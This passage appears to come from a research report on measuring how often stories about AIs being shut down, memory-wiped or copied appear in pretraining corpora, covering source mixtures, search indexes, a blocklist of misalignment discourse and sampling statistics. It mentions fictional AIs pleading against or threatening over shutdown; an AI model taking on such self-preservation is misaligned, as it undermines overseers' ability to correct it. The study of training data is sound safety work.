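| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| *Topics* | | | |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Literature | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% |

The DCLM quality filter nearly triples the share of creative writing, while the FineWeb-Edu filter reduces it and cuts entertainment and games to a fifth of their former shares. FineWeb doesn't use this educational filter, so a count from FineWeb would not apply to FineWeb-Edu.

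Filtering can increase a category's share of the corpus while reducing its total amount of text. Creative writing had about 3.8 billion tokens before filtering, 1.6 billion after the DCLM filter and 0.4 billion after the FineWeb-Edu filter. The share matters more for how often such text appears in a training run of fixed length, but someone collecting examples would care more about the total.

The category names can also mislead. "Creative writing" includes poems and song lyrics as well as stories. "Literature" covers criticism, linguistics and philosophy, while stories are classified by their subject, so a story about a robot might count as science and technology. Adding the two categories together therefore doesn't give the share of fiction. "Games" includes board games and gambling, and "entertainment" includes music, celebrities and nightlife.

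Researchers have to label a new sample after filtering, rather than measure how common shutdown stories are in each category once and adjust the totals for each filter. One of Wettig and colleagues' experiments suggests that such an adjustment would not work well. They trained models on randomly chosen pages in the same proportions of topics and formats that each filter had produced. This recovered 84 percent of the FineWeb-Edu filter's average improvement on benchmarks, but only 35 percent of the DCLM filter's. Much of the DCLM filter's effect seems to come from which pages it picks within each category, and those pages might contain more or fewer shutdown stories than the ones it rejects.

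Some developers also choose the proportions deliberately. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture that would most improve two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of common sense. The best mixture of formats for both together contained only 0.3 percent creative writing. A developer who used this mixture would remove most fiction without deciding whether stories about AI were harmful.

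### From prevalence to exposure

Exposure combines how much of each source goes into training with how common the stories are in that source:

exposure = Σ wₛ × pₛ

Here wₛ is the training weight of source s, its share of all training tokens, and pₛ is the share of that source's tokens that belong to shutdown stories. The sum runs over all sources. Both shares have to be measured in tokens, not documents.

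The table works through two invented sources.

| Source | Training weight | Prevalence | Contribution to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 0.5% | 2% | 0.01% |
| General web text | 80% | 0.05% | 0.04% |

In this example, shutdown stories are 40 times as common in fan fiction as in general web text, but fan fiction contributes only a quarter as much shutdown-story text. A training run of a trillion tokens would include 100 million tokens of shutdown stories from fan fiction and 400 million from the general web. Any other sources, such as code and scientific papers, would add to that total.

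The example also shows that a small error in the prevalence estimate for a large source can affect the total more than a large error for a small source. If the prevalence in general web text were 0.06 percent instead of 0.05 percent, its contribution would rise by 0.008 percentage points, almost as much as all the fan fiction contributes.

Repeating a source during training increases its weight in the estimate. Suppose the developer trains on the fan fiction four times and on everything else once. Fan fiction then makes up about 1.97 percent of the training tokens and general web text about 78.8 percent. Shutdown and copying stories from each of these sources make up about 0.039 percent of the training tokens, although the developer has added no new stories. Researchers should therefore record each source's size and how many times training passes over it.

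The sources must not overlap. Fan fiction often enters a corpus as part of Common Crawl, so a researcher who lists it as a separate source has to remove it from the general web text first to avoid counting the same stories twice.

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can determine how much weight each source received. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, and Baack notes that Meta did not disclose the data for Llama 2 either. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, which may reach pages that Common Crawl doesn't. Wettig and colleagues mention a method for inferring a private corpus's mixture from the rules its tokenizer uses to split words, but it would probably reveal only broad proportions, not the share of fan fiction.

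Outsiders can still calculate a range. If fan fiction made up between 0.1 and 2 percent of the training tokens, and the invented prevalence of 2 percent held, shutdown and copying stories from fan fiction would make up between 0.002 and 0.04 percent of the training tokens. This range may be narrow enough to rule out some claims, but a much better way to estimate exposure is to study a model whose developer has published both the corpus and the mixture.

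### Fan fiction

Fan fiction is fiction that fans write about existing characters or settings, usually for free. The best-documented source is Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit site run by the Organization for Transformative Works. AO3 celebrated its 15 millionth work in 2025, and in mid-2026 its home page listed 17.81 million.

Some fan fiction has certainly entered training corpora. The Organization for Transformative Works' *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* acknowledges that Common Crawl had collected AO3 pages, and that nobody can remove them from existing datasets. UBC Allard Law's *AO3 vs AI* reports that a writing tool based on GPT-3 could produce details of the "Omegaverse", an erotic fiction trope with a vocabulary that rarely appears outside fan communities. This is good evidence that the model's corpus contained fan fiction, but it doesn't show how much.

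In December 2022, AO3 asked Common Crawl not to crawl its site, and the block took effect on 23 December, according to *AO3 & AI Generated Content*, a page on the fan-run wiki Fanlore. AO3 also limits how quickly visitors can download pages and lets authors restrict their stories to registered users. Fanlore reports that many authors began doing this at the start of December 2022.

A corpus built from crawls between 2017 and 2022 could therefore contain a lot of AO3 text, while one built only from later crawls should contain very little. After the launch of ChatGPT, a fan author wrote in Gizmodo that the archive held over 11 million works. Comparing that figure with the 2026 total suggests that about a third of today's works are newer than the block. These newer works could still have reached a model through reposts or a company's own crawler. Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) chose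 works begun after the block for *FICSIM*, a dataset for testing how well models compare long stories, because those works were unlikely to be in training data. They note that this is no guarantee.

AO3 is also one of several platforms, as Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan point out in *Beyond Style*. In 2016, Smitha Milli and David Bamman put an older archive, FanFiction.net, at 55 billion tokens. The whole archive would make up 1.8 percent of a corpus the size of Dolma, which has about three trillion tokens. In Wettig and colleagues' unfiltered corpus, all creative writing, including published stories, poems and lyrics, made up only 1.9 percent. The two corpora differ, but one website is unlikely to supply nearly all the creative writing on the web.

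The size of an archive therefore sets only an upper limit on what it contributes to a corpus. The crawler takes a sample of pages, and developers then remove duplicates and text that is explicit or not in English. If the crawler saved a fifth of FanFiction.net and cleaning removed half of that, the archive's share would fall from 1.8 to about 0.18 percent. AO3's figures are even harder to convert to tokens, because they count works. One work that Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues use as an example has 82,212 words, while others are only a few paragraphs long. The works are also not all in English. In 2025, AO3's *Celebrating 1 Million Mandarin Chinese Fanworks* reported around 150 languages on the site.

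Researchers can estimate fan fiction's share of any open corpus that keeps web addresses by adding up the tokens from pages on fan fiction archives. This count gives a lower limit because it misses stories on personal blogs and general forums. The full size of the archives gives an upper limit.

#### Tags as an outside check

AO3 authors tag their stories, and researchers can use these tags to check a classifier's results. Authors can write any tags they like, and volunteers link those with the same meaning to a standard version. The site shows how many works use each standard tag, so a researcher could look up the totals for androids, artificial intelligence, memory loss and clones in a few minutes.

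Suppose that 40,000 of AO3's 17.8 million works are tagged for androids or belong to a series about them. This invented total is about 0.22 percent of the archive. If a classifier labeled 2 percent of AO3's tokens as part of shutdown stories, something would be wrong. Unless the tags had missed most of the relevant stories, the android works would have to be about nine times as long as the average work, even if every word in them described a shutdown.

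The tags probably miss many relevant stories. According to AO3's *Android Deviation* page, volunteers have not marked that tag as common, so readers can't use it to filter their searches. A very specific tag can be equally unhelpful. AO3's *13 Works in Inner Lives of Droids (Star Wars)* must leave out many of the archive's stories with droids. Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues found that nearly half the tags in their dataset referred to something specific to one fictional world. An author writing about Data may tag only his name, because readers already know he is an android.

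Tags also produce false positives. The long example in *FICSIM* is a Star Wars story with tags for original droid characters and for the memory issues of a man called Spar. A search for droids and memory problems would find it, but Spar is a human clone, so his memory problems don't make it a memory-wipe story under the codebook. "Clone" is a particularly bad search term for copying stories because it also matches stories about cloned humans.

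An android tag doesn't imply a shutdown either. Fanlore's *Robot* describes the typical plot as a robot's wish to be more human, and notes that fans often rewrite human characters as robots. *Embracing the Robotic* (Hogerhuis, 2026) links such stories on AO3 to queer and neurodivergent writers who reclaim the image of the robot. Many of these stories may be benign or tragic, but the tags alone don't show this. Tags are therefore much more useful for catching a wildly wrong estimate than for making an estimate.

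### Role-play forums

People on role-play forums write stories together by taking turns as the characters. There seems to be no published estimate of how much of this text exists or how much of it ends up in open corpora.

WebOrganizer gives only a very loose upper limit on the share of role-play. Its "comment section" category, at 8.3 percent, combines forums with comments under blog posts and news articles, because the language model did not reliably distinguish them. Role-play is presumably a small part of this category, though WebOrganizer may classify some role-play threads as creative writing instead.

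If 1 percent of the text in the comment category were role-play, role-play would make up 0.083 percent of the corpus. If 2 percent of that role-play consisted of shutdown stories, it would contribute about 0.0017 percent to exposure, far less than the invented figures for fan fiction and general web text. Even at 10 percent, the contribution would be only 0.0083 percent. Role-play therefore probably adds little to the total unless a developer includes a special collection of it or it makes up far more of the web than assumed here.

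In a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, Wettig and colleagues found 18,500 web domains with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million with fewer. The smaller domains probably include many role-play forums, along with small shops and personal blogs. A list of large websites would miss these forums, so a researcher would have to search the text itself to find them.

Common Crawl's coverage is also uneven. It can't collect forums that require a login, or role-play in private chats. On an open forum, it may save only some pages of a long thread, so the corpus could include a scene in which an AI begs not to be switched off but not what happens next. Labellers will probably use "outcome not shown" more often for forum threads than for published stories.

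Reddit needs separate treatment because it is both a source of forum posts and a way of choosing other pages. Dolma contains Reddit posts, while the Pile's Reddit-based collection contains pages that Reddit users linked to. That collection could include a newspaper's review of a robot film but not the Reddit discussion under the link. Johnson, Ash and colleagues found that narrative varies widely within Reddit, so a sample of posts from a few role-play communities wouldn't represent the whole site.

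### Film discussion

Film discussion is harder to define as a source because it appears in reviews, forums, encyclopedias and elsewhere. WebOrganizer's entertainment topic made up 8.1 percent of the unfiltered corpus. That figure is a poor estimate of film discussion and could be too high or too low, because the topic includes pages about music and celebrities but leaves out criticism that treats film as an art, which is classed under "art and design".

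Multiplying the share of entertainment pages by the share of each format gives a rough breakdown. This assumes that a page's format doesn't depend on its topic. Wettig and colleagues found that the two were close to independent overall, and made the same assumption when they designed their mixtures. The table shows the results for five formats.

| Entertainment pages by format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
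|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 1.85% | 0.26% | 2.29% |
| Comment section or forum | 0.67% | 0.07% | 1.09% |
| Knowledge article | 0.29% | 0.24% | 0.61% |
| Audio transcript | 0.20% | 0.03% | 0.45% |
| User review | 0.15% | 0.003% | 0.11% |

These are estimates, and they are less reliable after filtering because a filter may favour particular combinations of topic and format. Wettig and colleagues have released their labelled corpus, so a researcher can replace the estimates with real counts. Still, the pattern is plausible. Blogs may well contain more film discussion than user reviews do, and the FineWeb-Edu filter would remove most of the discussion while keeping almost all encyclopedia articles.

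Reviews are spread across several formats. A viewer's review on a ratings site counts as a user review, a category that also includes reviews of restaurants and hotels. A critic's review is more likely to count as a news article or nonfiction writing. Newspapers that now block Common Crawl will be missing from recent crawls, so professional critics' reviews may be getting rarer in open corpora. Many reviews leave out the ending, so even a long review of a film about a robot may omit how the robot dies.

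Plot summaries are more promising because they usually describe the whole story. WebOrganizer's "knowledge article" format includes Wikipedia and may include well-moderated fan wikis. Common Crawl has only some Wikipedia articles, but many developers add a complete copy of Wikipedia and may train on it several times. A short Wikipedia summary of *2001* can therefore contribute more to exposure than you would expect from its length, while a much longer account of HAL's shutdown on a fan wiki may get no extra weight.

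Scripts are harder to count. WebOrganizer's "audio transcript" format groups film transcripts with interviews, podcasts and court hearings. Many scripts circulate as PDF files, which Common Crawl rarely saves, so web corpora probably miss many of them. Commercial models may still have been trained on them, as the memorised scripts reported in *Experimental Narratives* suggest.

Some corpora include a separate collection of subtitles, such as OpenSubtitles in the Pile, which contains dialogue from films and television. Subtitles usually record what the characters say but not what they do. They would include HAL's pleading but not the astronaut removing its memory modules, so a labeller who follows the rule against using outside knowledge may have to mark the outcome as not shown.

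The same film can appear in all of these forms, and deduplication will keep them all. A token count should include every version, since a model trains on each one. But a thousand passages about HAL's shutdown all concern one very popular story, so researchers should report the number of different stories separately.

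## Finding candidate documents by keyword and index search

Nearly all documents in any corpus have nothing to do with artificial minds, so a random sample would contain very few shutdown or copying stories. A search can produce a set of candidates for labelling with a much higher share of these stories, and it can also count how often particular phrases occur.

A publicly released corpus can still be hard to search. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) points out that the search function on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets, doesn't work on a corpus of a dozen terabytes. Rereading all the text for every query would take far too long, so search tools read it once to build an index, then use the index to answer queries.

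### How an index counts phrases

An inverted index works like the index at the back of a book. For each word, it lists the documents that contain the word, usually with its positions in each one. To find "shut down the robot", the software finds the documents listed under all four words and checks whether the words appear next to each other in that order. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) used Elasticsearch, a search engine built on an inverted index, to search ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. Users can count the documents that contain a word or phrase, retrieve them, and combine terms with operators such as AND and OR.

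A suffix array is a list of every position in a text, sorted by the words that start there. The table shows one for "the robot slept and the robot died".

| Position of first word | Text from that position |
|---|---|
| 4 | and the robot died |
| 7 | died |
| 6 | robot died |
| 2 | robot slept and the robot died |
| 3 | slept and the robot died |
| 5 | the robot died |
| 1 | the robot slept and the robot died |

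Because the list is sorted, all occurrences of "the robot" form one unbroken block, here the last two rows. The software only has to find where the block starts and ends. To find each edge, it checks the middle row, determines which half of the list contains that edge, and repeats the process on that half. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes about 40 halvings per edge.

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built a search engine on this principle. Its index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for the position. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, building the index took about two days on one large machine and required 10 terabytes of disk space. Counting a phrase then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is.

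Infini-gram uses a suffix array, so it counts every occurrence of a phrase rather than the number of documents containing it. If a fan story repeats "don't shut me down" twelve times, the story adds twelve to infini-gram's total but only one to a document count. Infini-gram can trace each occurrence back to its document, so a researcher who wants a document count can remove the repeats.

The main drawback of suffix arrays is their size. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced it with a compressed version called an FM-index. It stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, plus a compressed, reordered copy of the text from which the software can work out the missing entries. They indexed 46 terabytes in about 50 days on a single machine. Searches are slower than with a full suffix array, but searching for a short phrase still takes less than half a second.

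| | Elasticsearch | infini-gram | infini-gram mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of index | Inverted index | Suffix array | FM-index |
| Basic count | Documents | Occurrences | Occurrences |
| Combining terms | Yes | Yes, up to 1,000 tokens apart | No |
| Index size relative to the text | About 2 times | About 6 times | 0.44 times |

### Which corpora anyone can search

Most researchers won't need to build an index, because they can query both versions of infini-gram online. In June 2026, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page listed DCLM-baseline (4.3 trillion tokens), Dolma (2.6 trillion), RedPajama, the Pile and C4, along with the training data of several OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. In July 2026, infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* page listed DCLM-baseline, the Pile and the seven monthly Common Crawl archives from January to July 2025, which together hold about 65 terabytes of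 text.

There seem to be no published counts of phrases such as "shut me down" in these corpora. But the two documentation pages include counts for "University of Washington", which show how much a result depends on the corpus.

| Corpus | Date of documentation | Occurrences | Occurrences per million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | June 2026 | 2,349,754 | 2,523 |
| DCLM-baseline | July 2026 | 3,202,538 | 1,086 |
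| Common Crawl, January 2025 | July 2026 | 893,632 | 295 |

DCLM-baseline has the most occurrences of the phrase, but RedPajama has more than twice as many per document. RedPajama's rate is also more than eight times that of the raw crawl, probably because RedPajama includes Wikipedia and scientific papers, while the crawl includes shops, spam and pages in other languages. A count for "HAL 9000" could vary just as much, so it is hard to interpret without the size of the corpus.

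Researchers should also record the date and the exact name of the index, because indexes can change, which would make a count labelled only "Dolma" hard to reproduce. According to infini-gram's *Changelog* (2024), a new version of Dolma became searchable on 28 June 2024, and the service planned to retire the previous version's index nine days later.

### Building the list of queries

A search can start with the names of fictional machines. "Skynet" and "HAL 9000" rarely refer to anything else, although NASA engineers and satellite operators also use such names. Shorter names are much more ambiguous. "HAL" is also an Indian aircraft manufacturer, a Japanese game developer and, if the search ignores capital letters, a surname and a common first name. Leaving it out would miss many scenes, because a story that introduces the HAL 9000 usually calls it HAL from then on. The best compromise is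 to require a second term nearby, such as "Bowman", the name of the surviving astronaut. A search for the android Data also needs a second term, because "data" is a common word.

Searching for names finds characters, so the next step is to add phrases for events such as shutdown or copying. The last step is to search for a word for a machine near a word for an event, which can find stories about little-known machines. The table gives examples of all three kinds of search, with some of the errors to expect.

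| Query | What it should find | What else it will find |
|---|---|---|
| "Terminator" | Discussion of the films | DNA sequences that end transcription, the line between day and night on the Moon |
| "shut me down" | Machines pleading or threatening | People describing an argument or a rejection |
| "wiped his memory" | Memory-wipe stories | Spy thrillers, stories about wizards |
| "restored from backup" | Copying stories | Instructions for repairing a server |
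| "robot" near "deactivated" | Shutdowns of unnamed machines | Login pages that ask users to prove they aren't robots |

The matching rules differ between tools. Infini-gram mini matches characters and is case-sensitive, so "HAL" also matches the start of "HALLOWEEN SALE". Matching by character can be useful, since "deactivat" finds "deactivate", "deactivated" and "deactivation" at once. Infini-gram matches whole tokens, so a researcher may have to search for each form separately.

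Infini-gram can handle the combined queries. In its syntax, OR binds more tightly than AND, so "robot OR android AND deactivated OR dismantled" matches either of the first two words near either of the last two. By default, "near" means within 100 tokens, and users can extend this to 1,000. A wider window catches scenes where the robot appears long before its shutdown, but also more documents where the two words are unrelated.

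Common words cause a more serious problem. If one part of an AND query has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram examines a random 50,000 documents and estimates the total from them. Suppose 5 million documents contain "robot", and in 100 of them the word occurs near "deactivated". A random 1 percent of the documents would include one of those 100 on average, and none about 37 percent of the time. The documentation warns that even a simple query such as "birds AND oil" can return zero for this reason.

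Users can raise the limit to 500,000, but for common words it would be safer to use an inverted index or scan the whole corpus. Elazar and colleagues also provide a scanning tool, which divides the corpus among many processors, applies the same rule to each part, and adds up the results. Scanning takes longer than consulting an index, but the rule can be as complicated as the researcher likes.

Before using any query, someone should read perhaps 50 of its results and note how many contain a shutdown or copying story. A query with low precision may still be worth the extra labelling, for example if "shut me down" finds only two machine stories in 50 documents but no other query finds those two. The results also have to be merged by document, because a synopsis of *2001* could match five queries and would otherwise count five times.

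Even a long keyword list will miss some stories. Here is an invented example: "They came for Iris at noon. The technician said it wouldn't hurt, and pressed his thumb to the panel behind her ear." A reader can tell that Iris is a machine and that someone is switching her off, but the passage contains no word for a machine or a shutdown.

### The Tice blocklist as a measuring instrument

The longest published list of this kind is the blocklist that Tice and colleagues used to remove AI discourse from training data. It contains 685 terms in nine categories.

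| Rule | Category | Examples | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Negative verbs | "deceives", "kills" | 172 |
| Two-stage | Intelligent entities | "robot", "ai" | 128 |
| Two-stage | Negative adjectives | "evil", "dangerous" | 112 |
| Two-stage | Existential-risk terms | "extinction" | 33 |
| Two-stage | Negative nouns | "consciousness", "goals" | 19 |
| Instant | General AI terms | "transformer", "LLM" | 151 |
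| Instant | Science-fiction agents | "Skynet", "HAL 9000" | 32 |
| Instant | AI safety organisations | "Redwood Research" | 29 |
| Instant | AI laboratories | "Anthropic", "OpenAI" | 9 |

The instant rule flags a document for a single term. The two-stage rule requires a term for an intelligent entity and a term from one of the rule's other categories. The software ignores capitalization and checks the whole document, so the two terms can be any distance apart. For example, a novel with a toy robot in its first chapter and a dangerous dog in its last would meet the two-stage rule.

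The blocklist flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the midtraining data, a smaller, higher-quality set of text used at the end of the models' initial training. Neither figure measures how common hostile AI stories are. Tice and colleagues deliberately accepted false alarms to avoid missing relevant text, since they wanted to compare models trained with and without AI discourse. They say the method is probably unsuitable for production training runs.

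Many of the flagged documents aren't stories. The two-stage rule flagged the most documents, but technical terms such as "machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks" dominate its 20 most frequent triggers. "Transformer" could also catch pages about electrical equipment. Tice and colleagues reproduce three flagged documents, none of which describes a machine's shutdown: a news report on a public meeting about military AI, an article on kinds of AI that developers should avoid, and a podcast transcript that includes an advertisement for a networking course and a remark about conflict between intelligent species.

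The 9.30 percent figure also partly reflects a design target. Tice and colleagues wanted a list that caught all 230 of their labelled misalignment documents while removing less than 10 percent of the training data. With a 20 percent limit, they could have added broader terms and reported a much larger share for the same corpus.

#### What catching all 230 documents shows

The blocklist met its first target, with no misses among the 230 documents. This sounds like perfect recall, but a list that misses a few relevant documents could easily get the same result. If the list misses a share *m* of all relevant documents, the chance that it catches every one of 230 random ones is

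(1 − m)²³⁰

This chance falls to 5 percent when *m* is about 1.3 percent. The rule of three, a common statistical shortcut that divides 3 by the number of cases, gives the same answer (3/230). So even under ideal conditions, the test couldn't rule out a miss rate of about 1.3 percent. In a corpus with a million relevant documents, a search with that miss rate would miss about 13,000 of them.

The true miss rate could be well above 1.3 percent. The calculation assumes that the relevant documents were chosen at random and played no part in building the list, but Tice and colleagues built their list around these 230. Most of the 529 labelled documents also came from web pages containing science-fiction terms, LessWrong articles, and a dataset of AI safety literature, and a list of science-fiction and AI safety terms should do well on such documents. The story about Iris would be unlikely to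 enter the test set, so missing it would not lower the score. Only a random sample of the text that the list left unflagged could show how far the true rate is above 1.3 percent.

The test provides almost no evidence about benign stories, because all 230 documents carried the misalignment label. The two-stage rule also needs a term such as "evil" or "extinction", which might not appear in a story about an unnamed robot that thanks its owner and goes to sleep for good. If researchers used the blocklist to collect candidates, they would find too few benign stories and overestimate the hostile share.

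The list could still be useful as a first pass for hostile stories. It cuts the text to less than a tenth of its size, and a classifier could then look for shutdowns, memory wipes and copying in what remains. For benign stories, researchers would have to add event terms that don't depend on anything bad happening, such as "powered down" or "final shutdown".

### Finding stories without the expected words

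Embedding search can find some of the stories that keywords miss. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Dense vector search computes an embedding for every passage in a corpus and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The query can be an entire example story, so searching with a benign shutdown scene might return the passage about Iris even though the two share no important words.

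Similarity search is useful for finding examples but unreliable for counting them, because it ranks passages by similarity and no natural cutoff separates shutdown stories from other stories. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) also describes its similarity measure as coarse and topical, with no regard for word order. The search could easily treat "the robot spared the engineer" and "the engineer spared the robot" as near matches, which is a serious problem for judging how a story frames the AI.

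Embedding a whole corpus would also take a lot of computation and storage. Splitting three trillion tokens into 200-token passages would give 15 billion passages, and a neural network would have to process every one. If each embedding had 768 two-byte numbers, the embeddings would take up about 23 terabytes. It would be more practical to embed a random sample, or only sources where AI shutdown and copying stories are likely, such as fan fiction.

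SoftMatcha 2 offers something between embedding search and exact search. It looks for a phrase in the usual order but accepts words with similar meanings, and it tolerates a few added or missing words. A search for "the robot was deactivated" could therefore also find "the android was dismantled". Each pair of words gets a similarity score *c*, where 1 means identical, and the software combines the scores for the phrase:

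similarity = 1 − log_β( Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1) + 1 ), with β = 10,000

The result is slightly lower than the score of the worst-matching pair of words, because the other pairs also reduce it. For example, comparing "gold medal" with "bronze medals" gives 0.63 for the first pair, 0.85 for the second and 0.62 for the whole phrase.

The number of possible substitutions grows quickly with the length of the phrase. To limit this, the software starts with words similar to the first one, drops any that don't occur in the corpus, extends the rest by one word, and drops the combinations that never occur. Yoneda and colleagues tested this on the 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, where 95 percent of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. An earlier version, described in *SoftMatcha* (2025), had worked only on corpora of billions of words.

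FineWeb-Edu is an unpromising corpus for finding machine stories because its educational filter removes most text about games and entertainment. The public demonstration searches a smaller English corpus of around 100 billion tokens. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences, so the software may treat "activated" as a good match for "deactivated". It also still needs a phrase to match, so it would probably miss Iris.

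Both methods may be most useful for improving the keyword list. A researcher can search with a dozen varied example stories, read the closest matches, and note any new wording, such as "decommissioned", "put to sleep" or "factory reset". The researcher can then use exact searches to count those phrases across the whole corpus.

### Counting what the model reads

All of these methods use the document as the basic unit, but a model trains on sequences of a fixed length. The training software typically joins documents and cuts the result into equal pieces, so a long story can be split across several sequences. A document count would treat "robot" and "deactivated" as occurring together even if they were 10,000 tokens apart and never appeared in the same training sequence.

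Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, wrote a tool called Batch Search that counts terms inside training sequences. They searched for about 10,000 terms in the roughly two trillion tokens of Dolma that OLMo models had been trained on, and the search took about a day on 900 processors. They also compared how often pairs of terms occurred together in the same sequence and in the same document, using the index from *What's In My Big Data?* for the document counts. They found about 94 co-occurrences within sequences for every 100 within documents.

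A 6 percent difference is small compared with the other errors in a keyword count, but the difference could be much larger for stories. The pairs in that study came from simple facts, such as a country and its capital, which writers often put in the same sentence. In a novel, a robot's introduction and its shutdown may be hundreds of pages apart.

Counting in training sequences also captures repetition of a source, which an estimate of exposure should include. But the method only works if the developer has released the data in its training order. Merullo and colleagues could reconstruct the sequences for OLMo but not for GPT-J, an older open model, so they had to use document counts for GPT-J.

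Sequence length can affect whether a story is split during training. Tice and colleagues used sequences of 2,048 tokens for pretraining and 16,384 for midtraining. If a 600-token shutdown scene starts at a random point in a sequence, it has about a 29 percent chance of being split at the shorter length and a 4 percent chance at the longer one. When the split falls between a machine's threat and its peaceful surrender, the model processes the surrender without the threat in its context.

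## Turning labels into an estimate with an error range

When a category is rare, most of the documents that a search or classifier flags can be false alarms. If 0.1 percent of documents contain a shutdown story, a classifier with 90 percent recall and 99 percent specificity has a precision of only about 8 percent. Even with 99.9 percent specificity, more than half the flagged documents would be false alarms. Checking only the flagged documents also doesn't show how many stories the classifier missed.

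### Labelling both sides of the screen

Statisticians call the solution two-phase sampling. In the first phase, software screens every document. In the second, people label a random sample of the flagged documents and another of the unflagged ones, then scale each result up to the size of its group. The table shows the calculation for an invented corpus of 100 million documents.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
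|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 2,000,000 | 98,000,000 |
| Documents labelled by hand | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| True cases found | 60 | 1 |
| Documents each label stands for | 2,000 | 9,800 |
| Estimated true cases | 120,000 | 9,800 |
| 95 percent range | 91,000 to 149,000 | 250 to 55,000 |

The estimated total is 129,800 documents, or about 0.13 percent of the corpus.

For the flagged group, the range comes from the usual formula for a proportion. The standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000), or 0.75 percentage points, and the 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 6 percent. This formula fails for the unflagged group because, with only one case in the sample, it gives a lower limit below zero. An exact method instead gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced one case. If 5.6 in every 10,000 unflagged documents were shutdown stories, a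 sample of 10,000 would contain one or none only 2.5 percent of the time, so 5.6 is the upper limit. Across 98 million documents, that rate gives about 55,000 shutdown stories.

Adding the two upper limits would exaggerate the uncertainty, because both estimates are unlikely to be that far too low at once. A better approximation is to square the distance from each estimate to its upper limit, add the squares, take the square root and add the result to the total estimate. The distances are about 29,000 for the flagged group and 45,000 for the unflagged group, which puts the upper limit for the total at about 183,000. The same method gives a lower limit of about 99,000, so between 0.10 and 0.18 percent of the documents contain a shutdown story.

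The unflagged group contains less than a tenth of the estimated cases but accounts for about 70 percent of the squared distance from the estimate to its upper limit. It also makes recall very uncertain. The best estimate is 92 percent (120,000 of 129,800), but recall would be only 69 percent if the unflagged group held 55,000 cases.

Calculating recall from the raw labels would give 60 out of 61, or 98 percent, which is too high. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) warns against this kind of shortcut. Labelling a larger fraction of the flagged documents than of the unflagged ones makes the classifier look better than it is, unless the researcher weights the labels back to the original corpus.

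These calculations assume that the human labels are correct. The one case found among the unflagged documents counts as 9,800 in the estimate, so a second person should check it against the codebook. Even if that label were wrong and the sample of 10,000 contained no cases, the whole unflagged group could still contain up to about 36,000.

### Where the next 1,000 labels should go

The best place for more labels depends on the size of each group and how much its documents vary. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the variance of this kind of estimate as

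variance = Σ πⱼ² × (1 − nⱼ/Nⱼ) × Sⱼ² / nⱼ

Here πⱼ is a group's share of the corpus, Nⱼ is its size, nⱼ is the number of labels it receives, and Sⱼ is the standard deviation of the labels within it. For a yes-or-no label with true rate p, Sⱼ is close to √(p(1 − p)).

Neyman allocation minimises this variance by giving each group labels in proportion to Nⱼ × Sⱼ. In the invented corpus, that product is about 475,000 for the flagged group and 980,000 for the unflagged group, so roughly a third of the labels should go to flagged documents. The table compares four ways to allocate the original 11,000 labels.

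| Design | Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole corpus | about 220 | about 10,780 | 34,300 |
| In proportion to group size | 220 | 10,780 | 33,400 |
| The worked example | 1,000 | 10,000 | 17,900 |
| Neyman allocation | 3,590 | 7,410 | 13,900 |

For rare outcomes, allocating labels in proportion to group size barely improves on a random sample, although it works well for more common ones. When Choi and colleagues estimated the accuracy of GPT-5.5 on a multiple-choice test from 200 labels, proportional allocation had a typical error of 2.46 percentage points, close to the 2.41 for Neyman allocation. The model was right about 80 percent of the time, so labels from every group were informative. For shutdown stories, proportional allocation would put 98 percent of the labels on documents that almost never contain such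 a story.

The next 1,000 labels should go to flagged documents. If 60 of them were true cases, as before, the range for the total would narrow from 99,000–183,000 to about 107,000–179,000. Labelling another 1,000 unflagged documents instead would most likely find no cases and give a range of 98,000–179,000. Both choices lower the upper limit by about the same amount, but only labelling flagged documents raises the lower limit. Lowering the upper limit substantially would take many more unflagged labels. With 10,000 more, and one more case among them, the plausible maximum for the unflagged group would fall from 55,000 cases to about 35,000.

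If the classifier gives scores, researchers can also group the unflagged documents by how close they scored to the threshold. Labelling a larger share of the few million near misses should turn up more stories, but researchers would learn little about the rest. Suppose there are 3 million near misses, and people have labelled about 9,700 of the other 95 million documents and found no stories. That larger group could still hold about 36,000 stories, including ones like the invented passage about Iris, which never uses a word for a machine.

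Nobody knows the rates in advance, so researchers usually label a small pilot sample first. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) tested this on online comments. The best choice of groups and allocation saved up to half the labelling effort, while the worst did no better than random sampling.

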